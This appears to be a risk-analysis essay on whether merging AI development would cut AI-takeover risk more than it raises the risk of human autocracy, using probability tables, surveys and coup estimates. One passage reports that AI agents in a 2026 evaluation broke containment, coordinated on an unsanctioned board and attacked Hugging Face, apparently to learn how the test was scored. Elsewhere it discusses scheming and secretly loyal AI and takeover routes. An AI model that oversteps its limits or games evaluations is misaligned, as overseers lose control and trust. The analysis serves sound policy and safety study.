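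### Two probabilities from the same person

Davidson has estimated both risks in interviews. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), he guessed that there was about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years. He put the risk at around 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. Cognitive Revolution later rebroadcast the interview with a transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

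He gave no figure for the next five years. He said the only risk he saw on that timescale came from the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously. In that case, a few people might control superintelligent AI within four years, and a seizure of power might follow a year later.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson again gave a 10% probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He said his probability of AI takeover was about the same. He considered coups the second most important danger from AI, after AI takeover, but thought extra work on coups would do more good because they receive less attention.

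Davidson reached the 10% by asking which steps towards a coup are likely. He expects very few companies to develop superintelligent AI, and their leaders or the government to be able to control how it is used. He thinks company leaders will quite likely use it to gain a little more influence. He is less sure that any of them would take a flagrant step, such as training AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person, before the rest of society imposed checks. The plan might also fail. He suggested about 40% for each of two such steps, which gives 16% if everything else favours the plotters. As he talked it through, he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup and the two risks add up.

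History provides only limited evidence for any probability estimate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Elected leaders have had more success in democracies by gradually removing the limits on their own power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. He thinks military coups could become feasible in mature democracies once machines replace soldiers. Controlling a tenth of the machines might be enough if the rest were programmed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

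A commenter in an online debate about gradual disempowerment gave very different estimates. They put the chance of gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power, with a loss of democracy, at about 40%, and the chance of direct takeover by scheming AI (AI that pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals) at about 10%.

The 40% covers several outcomes that the comparison counts separately. If all of it is human autocracy, c is 0.40, m is 0.10 and m/c is 0.25. If half is human autocracy and the other half is misaligned AI gradually gaining lasting control, c is 0.20, m is 0.30 and m/c is 1.5. Some of the 40% might also be neither, such as a world of several stable dictatorships. The commenter's numbers are therefore consistent with either verdict, depending on who would be in charge after democracy failed.

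### From a national coup to lasting world control

Davidson's 10% estimate is for a coup in one country, but human autocracy requires lasting control of the world. He thinks the United States would probably not dominate every other country if it avoided a coup, because many groups share power there, some of them are committed to trade and democracy, and competing companies would sell AI services abroad at low prices. A dictator could order those companies to charge other countries as much as possible and use foreign policy purely to gain power. A coup would therefore make an attempt at world control more likely.

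The country could attempt this by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, conquering other states, or putting its own people in charge of them. Davidson's example of the last is selling India AI systems secretly loyal to American interests. A large lead in AI would make all of this much easier. If China were only a few years behind, its ruler might use AI to make his own position permanent. The two powers might then compete or strike a deal, but two rival dictatorships would not count as human autocracy.

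The AI also has to be truly obedient, because a coup using AI that only seemed loyal counts towards m if the AI later takes control. Finally, the regime has to last, which Davidson finds easy to imagine.

The table multiplies Davidson's 10% by two sets of invented probabilities, each conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | World control is difficult | World control follows easily |
|---|---|---|
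| Coup in the United States | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The AI really obeys the plotters | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The new rulers extend their control to the whole world | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Their control lasts | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Lasting world control by this route | 0.026 | 0.077 |

Both results are below the base-case value of 0.10, so anyone who accepts Davidson's estimate needs to include other routes to human autocracy to reach 0.10. Davidson thinks there are some. He considers China and Russia at very large risk because their rulers already have much of the power that a coup would bring, and China might be strong enough to dominate the world. He also thinks the head of a single company could end up controlling the world, for example by monopolizing AI labour and using the profits to buy political influence.

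Davidson gives AI takeover and human takeover similar probabilities and leans towards thinking human takeover is worse, yet he ranks AI takeover as more important. With a badness ratio of 1.5, the expected loss from the American route to autocracy is 0.038 if world control is difficult and 0.115 if it follows easily, compared with 0.10 for a 10% chance of AI takeover. His ranking makes sense if most coups would stop short of world control, although he does not give this reason.

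### From a misaligned system to takeover

A misaligned AI system also has to get through several stages before it controls the world. The forum commenter put the chance of scheming AI at 20% but the chance that it leads to direct takeover at 10%, because precautions might stop it. Such precautions include AI control, which means monitoring and restrictions designed to keep a system safe even if its goals are bad.

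Davidson thinks scheming is technically harder than secret loyalty. A scheming system would have to work out by itself how to pass tests it had never seen, whereas a company that wanted a secretly loyal system could have a vast number of AI researchers teach it to pass the tests. He therefore expects secret loyalties to become possible earlier. This doesn't make autocracy more likely than AI takeover, because someone has to decide to create a secret loyalty, while scheming could arise by accident.

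The following invented probabilities give roughly the base-case value of m. Each is again conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers build AI capable of overpowering humanity | 0.90 |
| Some of these systems have dangerous goals that tests miss | 0.40 |
| Such systems try to gain control | 0.70 |
| They succeed, and people never regain control | 0.60 |
| AI takeover | 0.15 |

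Someone who doubts only one of these steps can get a far lower figure. If the chance that tests miss dangerous goals is 0.05 instead of 0.40, m falls to about 0.02. If every step except the first has a probability of 0.75, m rises to 0.38.

Breaking an event into steps can make it look less likely than it is. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance have a combined chance of about 11%, and an analyst can usually think of another step to add. The table also assumes a single route to takeover. Developers will probably build many powerful systems over many years, each of which might go wrong, and AI could gain lasting control gradually without making a distinct attempt.

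### Surveys and forecasts of AI takeover

The highest recent figures come from a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit on existential risk. They estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

This wording covers more than AI takeover, since it would include a pandemic that killed everyone. Some respondents might also have counted a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment, in which case part of the 25% belongs in c. But the wording leaves out anything after 2100. The respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, and one critic complained that organisers invite people to such events partly because they already share a set of ideas, and then present their answers as the view of the field.

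Older surveys of AI researchers found lower figures. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction, and its *FAQ* reports that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. One question covered only the next hundred years. AI Impacts argues that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time, so the median researcher put the general risk at 5% or more.

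Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the survey's questions, which asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The wording seems to matter. In one round, the median answer was 10% among people asked about human extinction or similar disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, and 5% among those asked about extinction from AI in general. The difference may be due to chance, because different people answered each question and many answers fell near the boundary between 5% and 10%. Even so, a factor of two in m is enough to change the verdict in the base case.

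Participants in an earlier forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave an even lower figure: roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, as reported by Saeri and colleagues. AI takeover could happen without extinction, so people who accept that estimate could reasonably choose a higher m.

### What the incidents of 2026 change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

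The incident shows that a leading developer failed to contain its agents, and that large numbers of agents can work together on something nobody authorized. That is a reason to raise the third probability in the table above, the chance that systems with dangerous goals act on them. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 increases m from 0.15 to 0.17.

It is much weaker evidence about the other steps. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That goal was narrow and came from the test, and METR's findings do not suggest that the agents wanted lasting power. OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers about a week after the attack ended and moved to contain them. A takeover would require systems to keep control while people, probably with the help of other AI, tried to stop them.

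Incidents also lead to precautions. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. If such responses reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.60 to 0.55, m falls back to 0.16. People who already expected an incident like this when they chose their value of m have little reason to change it.

The agents did not try to take over the world, but this is not very reassuring either, because a system that could not succeed would have no reason to try, whatever its goals were. Evidence about whether more capable systems hide stable goals from their developers would shift m most, and the attack on Hugging Face does not provide it.

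It could also raise or lower c. Agents that can break into a company's computers would be useful to someone planning a coup, but agents that ignore their limits would be hard to trust with a secret plot.

### Ranges and ratios

Reasonable ranges for testing the comparison are 0.02 to 0.40 for m and 0.02 to 0.25 for c. Like the range for r, they are judgments.

The bottom of the range for m is slightly below the tournament's 3% and would suit someone who thinks developers will almost certainly notice dangerous goals in time. The top is slightly above the 34% average from the 2026 summit. The bottom of the range for c is close to the estimate for the American route when world control is difficult, plus a little for other countries. The top would suit someone who thinks that more than half of the forum commenter's 40% comes from human autocracy, or that several governments and companies each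 have a realistic chance of gaining control.

The table shows the ratio each source implies. The Delphi figures are for catastrophic harm by 2030, and the others are rough guesses adjusted as described above.

| Source and reading | AI risk | Human risk | m/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum commenter, all of the 40% is autocracy | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Saeri and colleagues, with mitigations | 9% | 11% | 0.82 |
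| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | 17% | 18% | 0.94 |
| Davidson, any coup in the United States | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Davidson, world control follows easily | 10% | 7.7% | 1.3 |
| Forum commenter, the 40% split equally | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Davidson, world control is difficult | 10% | 2.6% | 3.9 |

With the other inputs at their base-case values, centralization is favoured if m/c is above 1.25. Davidson's unadjusted figures and both Delphi results give a lower ratio. His ratio rises above 1.25 if c includes only the coups that lead to lasting world control, but adding a few percentage points to c for China or for a company could bring it back below.

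These sources also don't specify whether their figures assume that development stays divided, which m and c are defined to assume. If forecasters think centralization might happen, their figures already include some of its effects. Suppose Davidson's two 10% figures include a 30% chance of centralization with the base-case effect sizes, a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The AI takeover figure is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94 times m, and the autocracy figure is 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15 times c. This makes m about 10.6% and c about 8.7%, and raises the ratio of m to c from 1.0 to 1.22, almost enough to change the verdict.

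Combining the extremes of the two ranges gives ratios from 0.08 to 20, a much wider range than the table's 0.25 to 3.9. The extreme combinations are hard to defend, because someone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to make one danger likely also has a reason to take the other seriously. But the table rests on one survey and two people's guesses, so a ratio somewhat outside its range would not be surprising.

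## How much centralizing AI development changes each risk

The comparison depends on two effect sizes as well as the baseline probabilities: how much centralization cuts the risk of AI takeover (a) and how much it raises the risk of human autocracy (b). Nobody has measured either effect, because the frontier AI companies have never merged and neither disaster has ever happened, so estimates have to come from arguments about mechanisms. Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western project goes through the main mechanisms and suggests a direction for some of them, but it doesn't estimate their sizes.

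### Racing between Western companies

With no Western rivals, a merged project would have less reason to neglect safety. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, partly because teams inside one project might still race each other. Regulation could also slow separate companies down, so the benefit of merging includes only what regulation would not have achieved anyway.

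Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want and can recognise them. But customers can't tell whether a chatbot has hidden goals, so this "race to the top" probably does more to reduce faults they can see, such as rudeness, than to prevent an AI takeover.

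In the United States, strict regulation looked unlikely at the end of 2026. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that companies need a slowdown while their models are around human level, to allow time for testing. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin doubts that rules strong enough to matter would get that many votes at today's level of concern. If he is right, the alternative to a merger is a fast race, and *a* is larger than Forethought supposes. However, a government that refuses to regulate AI companies might not run a merged project cautiously either.

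### The race with China

A merged Western project would still have a rival in China. Forethought thinks this race depends mainly on the size of the American lead, since a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Pooling the computing power of all Western companies should lengthen the lead. Berg and Ho estimate in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that a US national project could bring forward the growth of computing power for AI by two years.

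The value of those two years depends on how China reacts and how the project uses them. If China did nothing and the whole gain went into a longer lead, the project could pause for two years at the most dangerous stage without shortening its original lead. If China merged its own projects and gained eighteen months, the pause could last only six months. If the project never paused, dangerous systems would arrive two years earlier, after less safety research.

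Forethought gives several reasons why the US lead over China might not grow. China might centralize faster and more efficiently than the United States. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had promoted the project as the way to beat China would also find it hard to call for a pause.

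Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A Western merger could therefore start the race that its supporters want to win. They warn that the race could end in an American defeat, a war or a loss of control over AI.

This argument is strongest against projects built for speed. For example, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) calls for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, whose stated objective is US domination. A merged project that limited its pace and let China verify the limits would be less provocative, though China might not believe what it was shown.

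### Theft of AI models

Anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without training it. If China stole American weights, the US lead would shrink and the pressure to race would grow. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from US companies.

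Forethought agrees that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems to guard and more resources for guarding them. But the project would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more employees and buildings to protect. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

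The risk that model weights are stolen depends partly on the number of targets. As a hypothetical example, if three companies each had an independent 20% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A merged project could then be more than twice as likely as any one company to have its weights stolen and still reduce the overall risk. But the companies' risks are not independent, since the same spies might use the same software flaw against all three. If a theft from one always meant a theft from all three, the chance would be only 20%, and a merged project would reduce the risk only if its own chance were lower than that.

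Forethought concludes that merging AI projects is more likely to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which is highly skilled and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

### How a could be negative

If each mechanism multiplies the risk of AI takeover by some factor, the overall effect is the product of these factors. The values in the table are invented. A factor of 0.85 means that a mechanism cuts the risk by 15%, and 1.10 means that it raises the risk by 10%.

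| Mechanism | Merger provokes China | Middle case | Merger gains time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less racing between Western companies | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Changes in the race with China | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Changes in the theft of weights | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Less competition on safety | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Overall factor | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| a | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The race with China is the mechanism most likely to make *a* negative. In the middle case, China's reaction would have to raise the risk of AI takeover by about 25% to do so. A smaller reaction would be enough if ending the race between Western companies achieved little, as in the first column. Theft could also lower *a* if the merged project attracted attacks it couldn't stop.

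If a is negative and b is positive, centralization has a negative net benefit at any positive badness ratio r. If a is −0.1 and the other inputs keep their base-case values, the net benefit is −0.015 − 0.025 = −0.040. Only someone with an r below −0.3, who considers autocracy much better than an outcome with neither takeover nor autocracy, would still favour a merger.

### Why centralization probably makes autocracy more likely

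A coup using AI is easier for people who have much better systems than everyone else. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers to rivals that do, so advanced AI spreads to other firms, public bodies and ordinary people. A single project doesn't face that pressure, so Forethought expects the rest of the world to have less access to AI, and therefore less power to resist or bargain.

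A merger would also bring AI development closer to the government. Forethought expects any frontier project to work closely with the US government, but the president and other officials could give one project far more attention than they could give each of five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other, so people who wanted to seize power would have fewer separate institutions to win over or defeat.

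Centralizing development would probably also make secret loyalties easier to install, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them. But competition could make them easier to install too, because the head of a company in a fierce race can plausibly claim there is no time for internal checks, even if their real reason for avoiding the checks is different.

A project that people expect to become enormously powerful may also attract people who want that power. If so, b depends partly on who would be running the project years after the merger, which its founders can't know.

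### Forethought's tentative verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralization is bad overall, because it would reduce AI takeover risk only a little (a small a) and raise the risk of human autocracy a lot (a large b). It expects a small a because China would speed up, and because regulation and competition on safety would make separate projects tolerable. It expects a large b because a merged project would be an extreme concentration of power, and it has seen no plan for safeguards that looks nearly strong enough.

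The authors put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. This low estimate makes their conclusion easier to reach. If m and c were both 10% and autocracy were exactly as bad as AI takeover, a merger would be worthwhile only if a were larger than b.

The authors also list ways they could be wrong. It may be possible to secure one project but not several, regulation may fail to slow the companies, and China may lack the computing power to respond. Any of these would raise *a*. Someone might devise a reliable way for a single project to share access and prevent coups, which would lower *b*. Their most confident claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

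### The case for a single project

The most complete case for a large a together with a small b also comes from Forethought, in its 2026 note on an international project. Forethought argues that even a temporary monopoly on AGI would let the developer slow down as AI began to improve itself rapidly, when a pause of just a few months could be hugely valuable. The developer could also ban especially dangerous uses, give priority to less military ones and protect the weights more easily. To keep b small, the project should leave no single country in control of superintelligence, and preferably have a coalition of democracies govern it. The note is tentative work in progress that its author does not plan to continue.

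The note on an international project does not contradict the verdict against a Western merger. The Western project in the 2024 note would be closely tied to one government, whereas several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the international one. The two notes also differ in what a lead is expected to achieve. A coalition that restricted other countries' access to AI hardware might have time for a pause that a country racing China would not.

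Other supporters doubt that companies or ordinary government procedures can handle the danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) warned that policymakers did not have time for drawn-out consultations when AI might soon automate its own research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory (remarks reproduced by SoylentNews).

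Another argument for a small b is that power is already in too few hands. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs" while people's freedom is at stake. If company owners are likely to gain lasting control anyway, c is already high, and moving their systems to a government that voters can replace might add little to the risk or even reduce it. The argument is weaker if the person most likely to seize power is a head of state, who would then control both the AI and the army.

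Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects a government project whether or not it is a good idea. In *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*), he predicts that frightening demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, will persuade officials to act, just as evidence that an atomic bomb was possible led to the Manhattan Project. This forecast does not estimate a or b. But if it is right, the choice is between better and worse versions of a single project, and Forethought agrees that people should then start work on a good version early.

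Critics question the comparison with the Manhattan Project. An article in Lawfare argues that AGI will be a general-purpose technology and that its mere existence will not bring a decisive strategic advantage, so a country's success will depend on how well it uses AI throughout society. If so, a lead in AI is worth less, including to a would-be dictator, and both a and b may be smaller. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution produces similar calls for central control. That is a reason to be suspicious of the argument for centralizing AI, but no earlier technology could have replaced soldiers, officials and scientists all at once.

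### How design changes b

Rules could limit a merged project's power. Forethought suggests confining the project to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Other rules could limit its ties to the government, require it to disclose what its systems can do, and forbid it to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in the media.

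Such rules are weak because someone can change them. A company with competitors loses business to them if it stops selling its best system, but only a law would penalize a monopoly for doing so. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough.

Dividing control among governments might be harder to undo. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a body in which the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches, and each founding member would hold only part of the encrypted weights.

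To seize the project, a US president would need to obtain the other parts of the weights or train a new model, and keep the American data centres running while foreign leaders tried to shut them down. This is much harder than ordering a national project to obey. But under the plan, the project would contract out development to one or more companies, and someone there could make a model secretly loyal before its weights were divided.

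The model for this plan is Intelsat, an international organisation founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together. But the Intelsat case provides no estimate of b, because communications satellites could not have helped their operators replace an army.

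### How concentrated power would become anyway

If one company would end up dominating AI even without a merger, a merger adds less to the risk of autocracy. The main reasons to expect this are that training costs keep rising and that the first company to automate AI research might improve its systems so fast that nobody could catch up.

Forethought does not think either makes a single project inevitable. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can share the market and both make a profit. Competition law also makes monopolies difficult. Governments could keep a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

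An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of human autocracy is 15% if one project dominates and 5% if several stay close together. If k is the chance that one comes to dominate without a merger, then

c = 0.15·k + 0.05·(1 − k).

With k at 0.5, c is 10%, as in the base case. A merged project as dangerous as a dominant company would raise this to 15%, which gives the base-case b of 0.5. The table shows b for other values of k and for safer or more dangerous merged projects.

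| Chance that one project dominates anyway, k | c | b if the merged project brings an 11% chance of autocracy | b if 15% | b if 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.57 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 13% | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

In one cell, b is negative because one company would probably have come to dominate anyway, and the merged project has better safeguards than that company would have had. The table also shows that b and c are linked, since a higher k raises c and lowers b.

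### Proposals and government steps in late 2026

Forethought's international project is one of the few proposals under discussion in late 2026 that would centralize AI development. Ackerman's proposal to nationalize the AI companies would put them under one owner, but the government could still let them compete. Nationalizing them in this way would bring them closer to the state but do little to end the race, so it might raise the risk of autocracy without much reducing the risk of AI takeover.

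Most American measures regulate AI companies without merging them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt advanced development at all companies at once until the department had staff and safety rules in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Congress was also considering tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could lengthen the American lead without a merger.

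The Trump administration has set up two "Super Intelligence" bodies, but neither has the function of centralizing AI development. The Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton, will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates investigations and prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Standard reports that an executive order also rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models.

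A government can gain influence over AI companies while they remain separate. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies and vetoes on national security grounds. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. In early 2026, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to accept government contracts. Measures like these could raise c before any merger.

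Some international proposals would centralize AI development, and others would regulate it. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes putting computing resources under an international organisation, which would centralize a vital input and perhaps also development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which would mean the United States giving up its lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that this plan would make research transparent and let many companies and countries get close to the frontier, so that neither AI systems nor a small group of people could take control.

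A plan that slowed all AI developers could achieve much of the risk reduction expected from a merger, so the merger would add less. In the base case, a merger lowers the risk of AI takeover from 15% to 12%. If regulation had already lowered it to 13%, the merger would remove only one more percentage point, and a would be 0.08 instead of 0.2. With the other inputs unchanged, the net benefit would then be 0.010 − 0.025 = −0.015. Comparing a well-run merger with an unregulated race therefore overstates the merger's own effect.

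### Effects outside the two disasters

Centralization would have other effects, which the formula can include as a separate term:

net benefit = a·m − r·b·c + d.

Here d is the value of everything else that centralization changes, with the loss from AI takeover still set to 1. In the base case, a d of −0.005, a loss 0.5% as large as the loss from AI takeover, cancels the whole net benefit of centralization.

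Some outcomes are easy to count twice. Many people want the United States to develop AGI before China because they fear a Chinese world dictatorship, but that outcome is a human autocracy and belongs in b. An AI takeover that results from stolen weights belongs in a. The rest, d, includes terrorism with stolen models, wars that lead to neither AI takeover nor autocracy, and differences in how good the future is if both are avoided. Which country reaches advanced AI first belongs in d only if it affects one of these, for example by giving democracies more influence in a world that nobody controls.

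Each of the following invented cases changes the net benefit by about 0.005:

- Stolen or leaked models bring a 2% chance of a catastrophe as bad as AI takeover, and a merger cuts this by a quarter. The net benefit doubles.
- A merger raises the chance of a major war by 2.5 percentage points, and the war would lose a fifth as much value as AI takeover. The net benefit disappears.
- A merger leaves people with less access to AI and less influence, which makes the neither outcome slightly worse, by 0.7% of the loss from AI takeover. As this outcome has a 73% chance under centralization, the net benefit again disappears.

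The third case does not depend on a disaster. Forethought argues that concentrated power leaves fewer people able to shape the future and makes humanity less likely to explore many different ways of living. Someone who considers this a serious loss could reject a merger in the base case even if it never led to a dictatorship.

### Illustrative ranges

Reasonable ranges for testing the comparison are −0.1 to 0.4 for a and 0.1 to 2 for b. Like the ranges for the other inputs, they are judgments.

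The top of the range for a represents a merger that gains a lot of time and uses it well. If half of the risk of AI takeover comes from haste, and a merger removes four-fifths of that half, a is 0.4. The other half comes from the difficulty of alignment, which a merger does not change. An early worldwide monopoly willing to pause for years might do better, but none of the projects described above is close to existing. The bottom of the range represents a merger that provokes China and brings little benefit. A merger could do more harm than that, but a lower limit would add little to the test, because any negative a already counts against centralization.

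For b, the bottom of the range suits someone who expects strong safeguards or thinks one company would dominate anyway. Negative values are possible but require both conditions, and Forethought's doubts about safeguards are a reason not to rely on that. At the top of the range, centralization triples the risk of autocracy, which fits the view that competition is now the main barrier to a seizure of power and that a merged project would be closely tied to a single government.

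Some combinations of extreme values are impossible. If c is 0.25 and b is 2, the chance of human autocracy under centralization is 75%, which leaves at most 25% for AI takeover. In that case, m could be 0.40 only if a were at least 0.375, which is close to the top of its range.

These ranges cover very different projects. A hurried national merger might have a = 0.05 and b = 1.5, while a carefully divided international project might have a = 0.35 and b = 0.3. With the base-case values of m and c, the break-even badness ratio is 0.05 for the merger and 1.75 for the international project. Almost everyone should therefore reject the merger, but even many people who think autocracy is worse than AI takeover should accept the international project. These invented figures are consistent with Forethought's view that the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters more than the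 number of projects.

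## Which inputs reverse the verdict, alone and together

In the base case, centralization comes out ahead by only 0.005, so a modest error in any input could change the verdict. Confidence in the verdict should depend on how far the inputs can move and whether they move singly or together. The figures below are illustrative, as are the ranges they start from.

### One input at a time

An input's threshold is the value at which the net benefit, a·m − r·b·c, equals zero with the other four inputs at their base-case values. For m, solving 0.2·m = 0.025 gives a threshold of 0.125. The table shows each input's threshold and the net benefit at both ends of its range.

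| Input | Base case | One project wins if the input is | Range | Net benefit at the bottom | Net benefit at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, badness ratio | 0.5 | below 0.60 | 0.1 to 1.5 | +0.025 | −0.045 |
| m, chance of AI takeover | 0.15 | above 0.125 | 0.02 to 0.40 | −0.021 | +0.055 |
| c, chance of autocracy | 0.10 | below 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | +0.025 | −0.033 |
| a, cut in m | 0.2 | above 0.167 | −0.1 to 0.4 | −0.040 | +0.035 |
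| b, rise in c | 0.5 | below 0.60 | 0.1 to 2 | +0.025 | −0.070 |

Every input can reverse the verdict by itself. Varying b, the rise in autocracy risk, across its range changes the net benefit most, by 0.095. The change is 0.076 for m, 0.075 for a, 0.070 for r and about 0.058 for c.

Serious estimates also fall on both sides of the thresholds. Davidson's estimate of roughly 10% for AI takeover is below the 12.5% threshold, and the 25% median from the February 2026 summit survey is well above it. Two people who agreed on everything else could therefore disagree about a merger because they trusted different forecasts.

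Changes in r, b and c can reduce the net benefit by more than they can increase it. Even if one of these inputs fell to zero, the net benefit could rise only to 0.030, the value of the AI takeover risk that a merger removes. As they rise, the only limit on the cost is that a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Why b has the largest swing

The formula gives b almost the same weight as each of the other four inputs. Centralization wins when the quotient a·m/(r·b·c) is greater than 1. Raising a or m by 10% raises the quotient by 10%, and raising r, b or c by 10% lowers it by about 9%. In the base case the quotient is 1.2, so the verdict changes if a or m falls by a sixth, or if r, b or c rises by a fifth.

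The swings differ because the top of the range for b is four times its base-case value, while the top of the range for a is twice its base-case value. If the range for b stopped at 1, the worst net benefit from b would be −0.020, and b would have the smallest swing of the five instead of the largest. Saltelli and colleagues write that a good sensitivity measure should, among other things, reflect both the width of an input's range and how probability is spread across it.

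So the ranking mostly reflects which inputs people know least about. Anyone who can defend a narrower range for b, perhaps because they are assessing a particular project with particular safeguards, will probably get a different ranking.

The reduction in AI takeover risk, a, is partly an exception because its range includes negative values, which mean that a merger increases the risk. Lowering a positive a by a percentage never makes it negative, but if a is negative, a merger comes out worse whatever positive values the other inputs take.

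### Two inputs at a time

Testing one input at a time can miss reversals that need two changes. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves a net benefit of +0.0025, as does raising c from 0.10 to 0.11, so the verdict appears to survive a 10% error. But if both inputs rise by 10%, the cost is 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.11 = 0.03025, which exceeds the benefit by 0.00025 and reverses the verdict.

One table can show most of what separate tables for all ten pairs of the five inputs would, because the verdict depends only on m/c, a/b and r. Each cell below gives the break-even value of the badness ratio r, which is (m/c) × (a/b). Centralization wins if r is lower than that value. "Always" means centralization wins at every r from 0.1 to 1.5, and "never" means it wins at none of them.

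| | a/b = 0.1 | a/b = 0.4 | a/b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/c = 0.25 | 0.025 (never) | 0.1 (never) | 0.25 |
| m/c = 1 | 0.1 (never) | 0.4 | 1 |
| m/c = 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 (always) | 4 (always) |

In five of the nine cells, people who disagree about how bad autocracy is can still agree about what to do. (In the two cells with a break-even of exactly 0.1, the options tie at the bottom of the range.) The disagreement about r matters in the other four cells, including the one closest to Davidson's figures. He gives AI takeover and a US coup about the same probability, and the base-case effect sizes give an a/b of 0.4, so a merger is better only if r is below 0.4.

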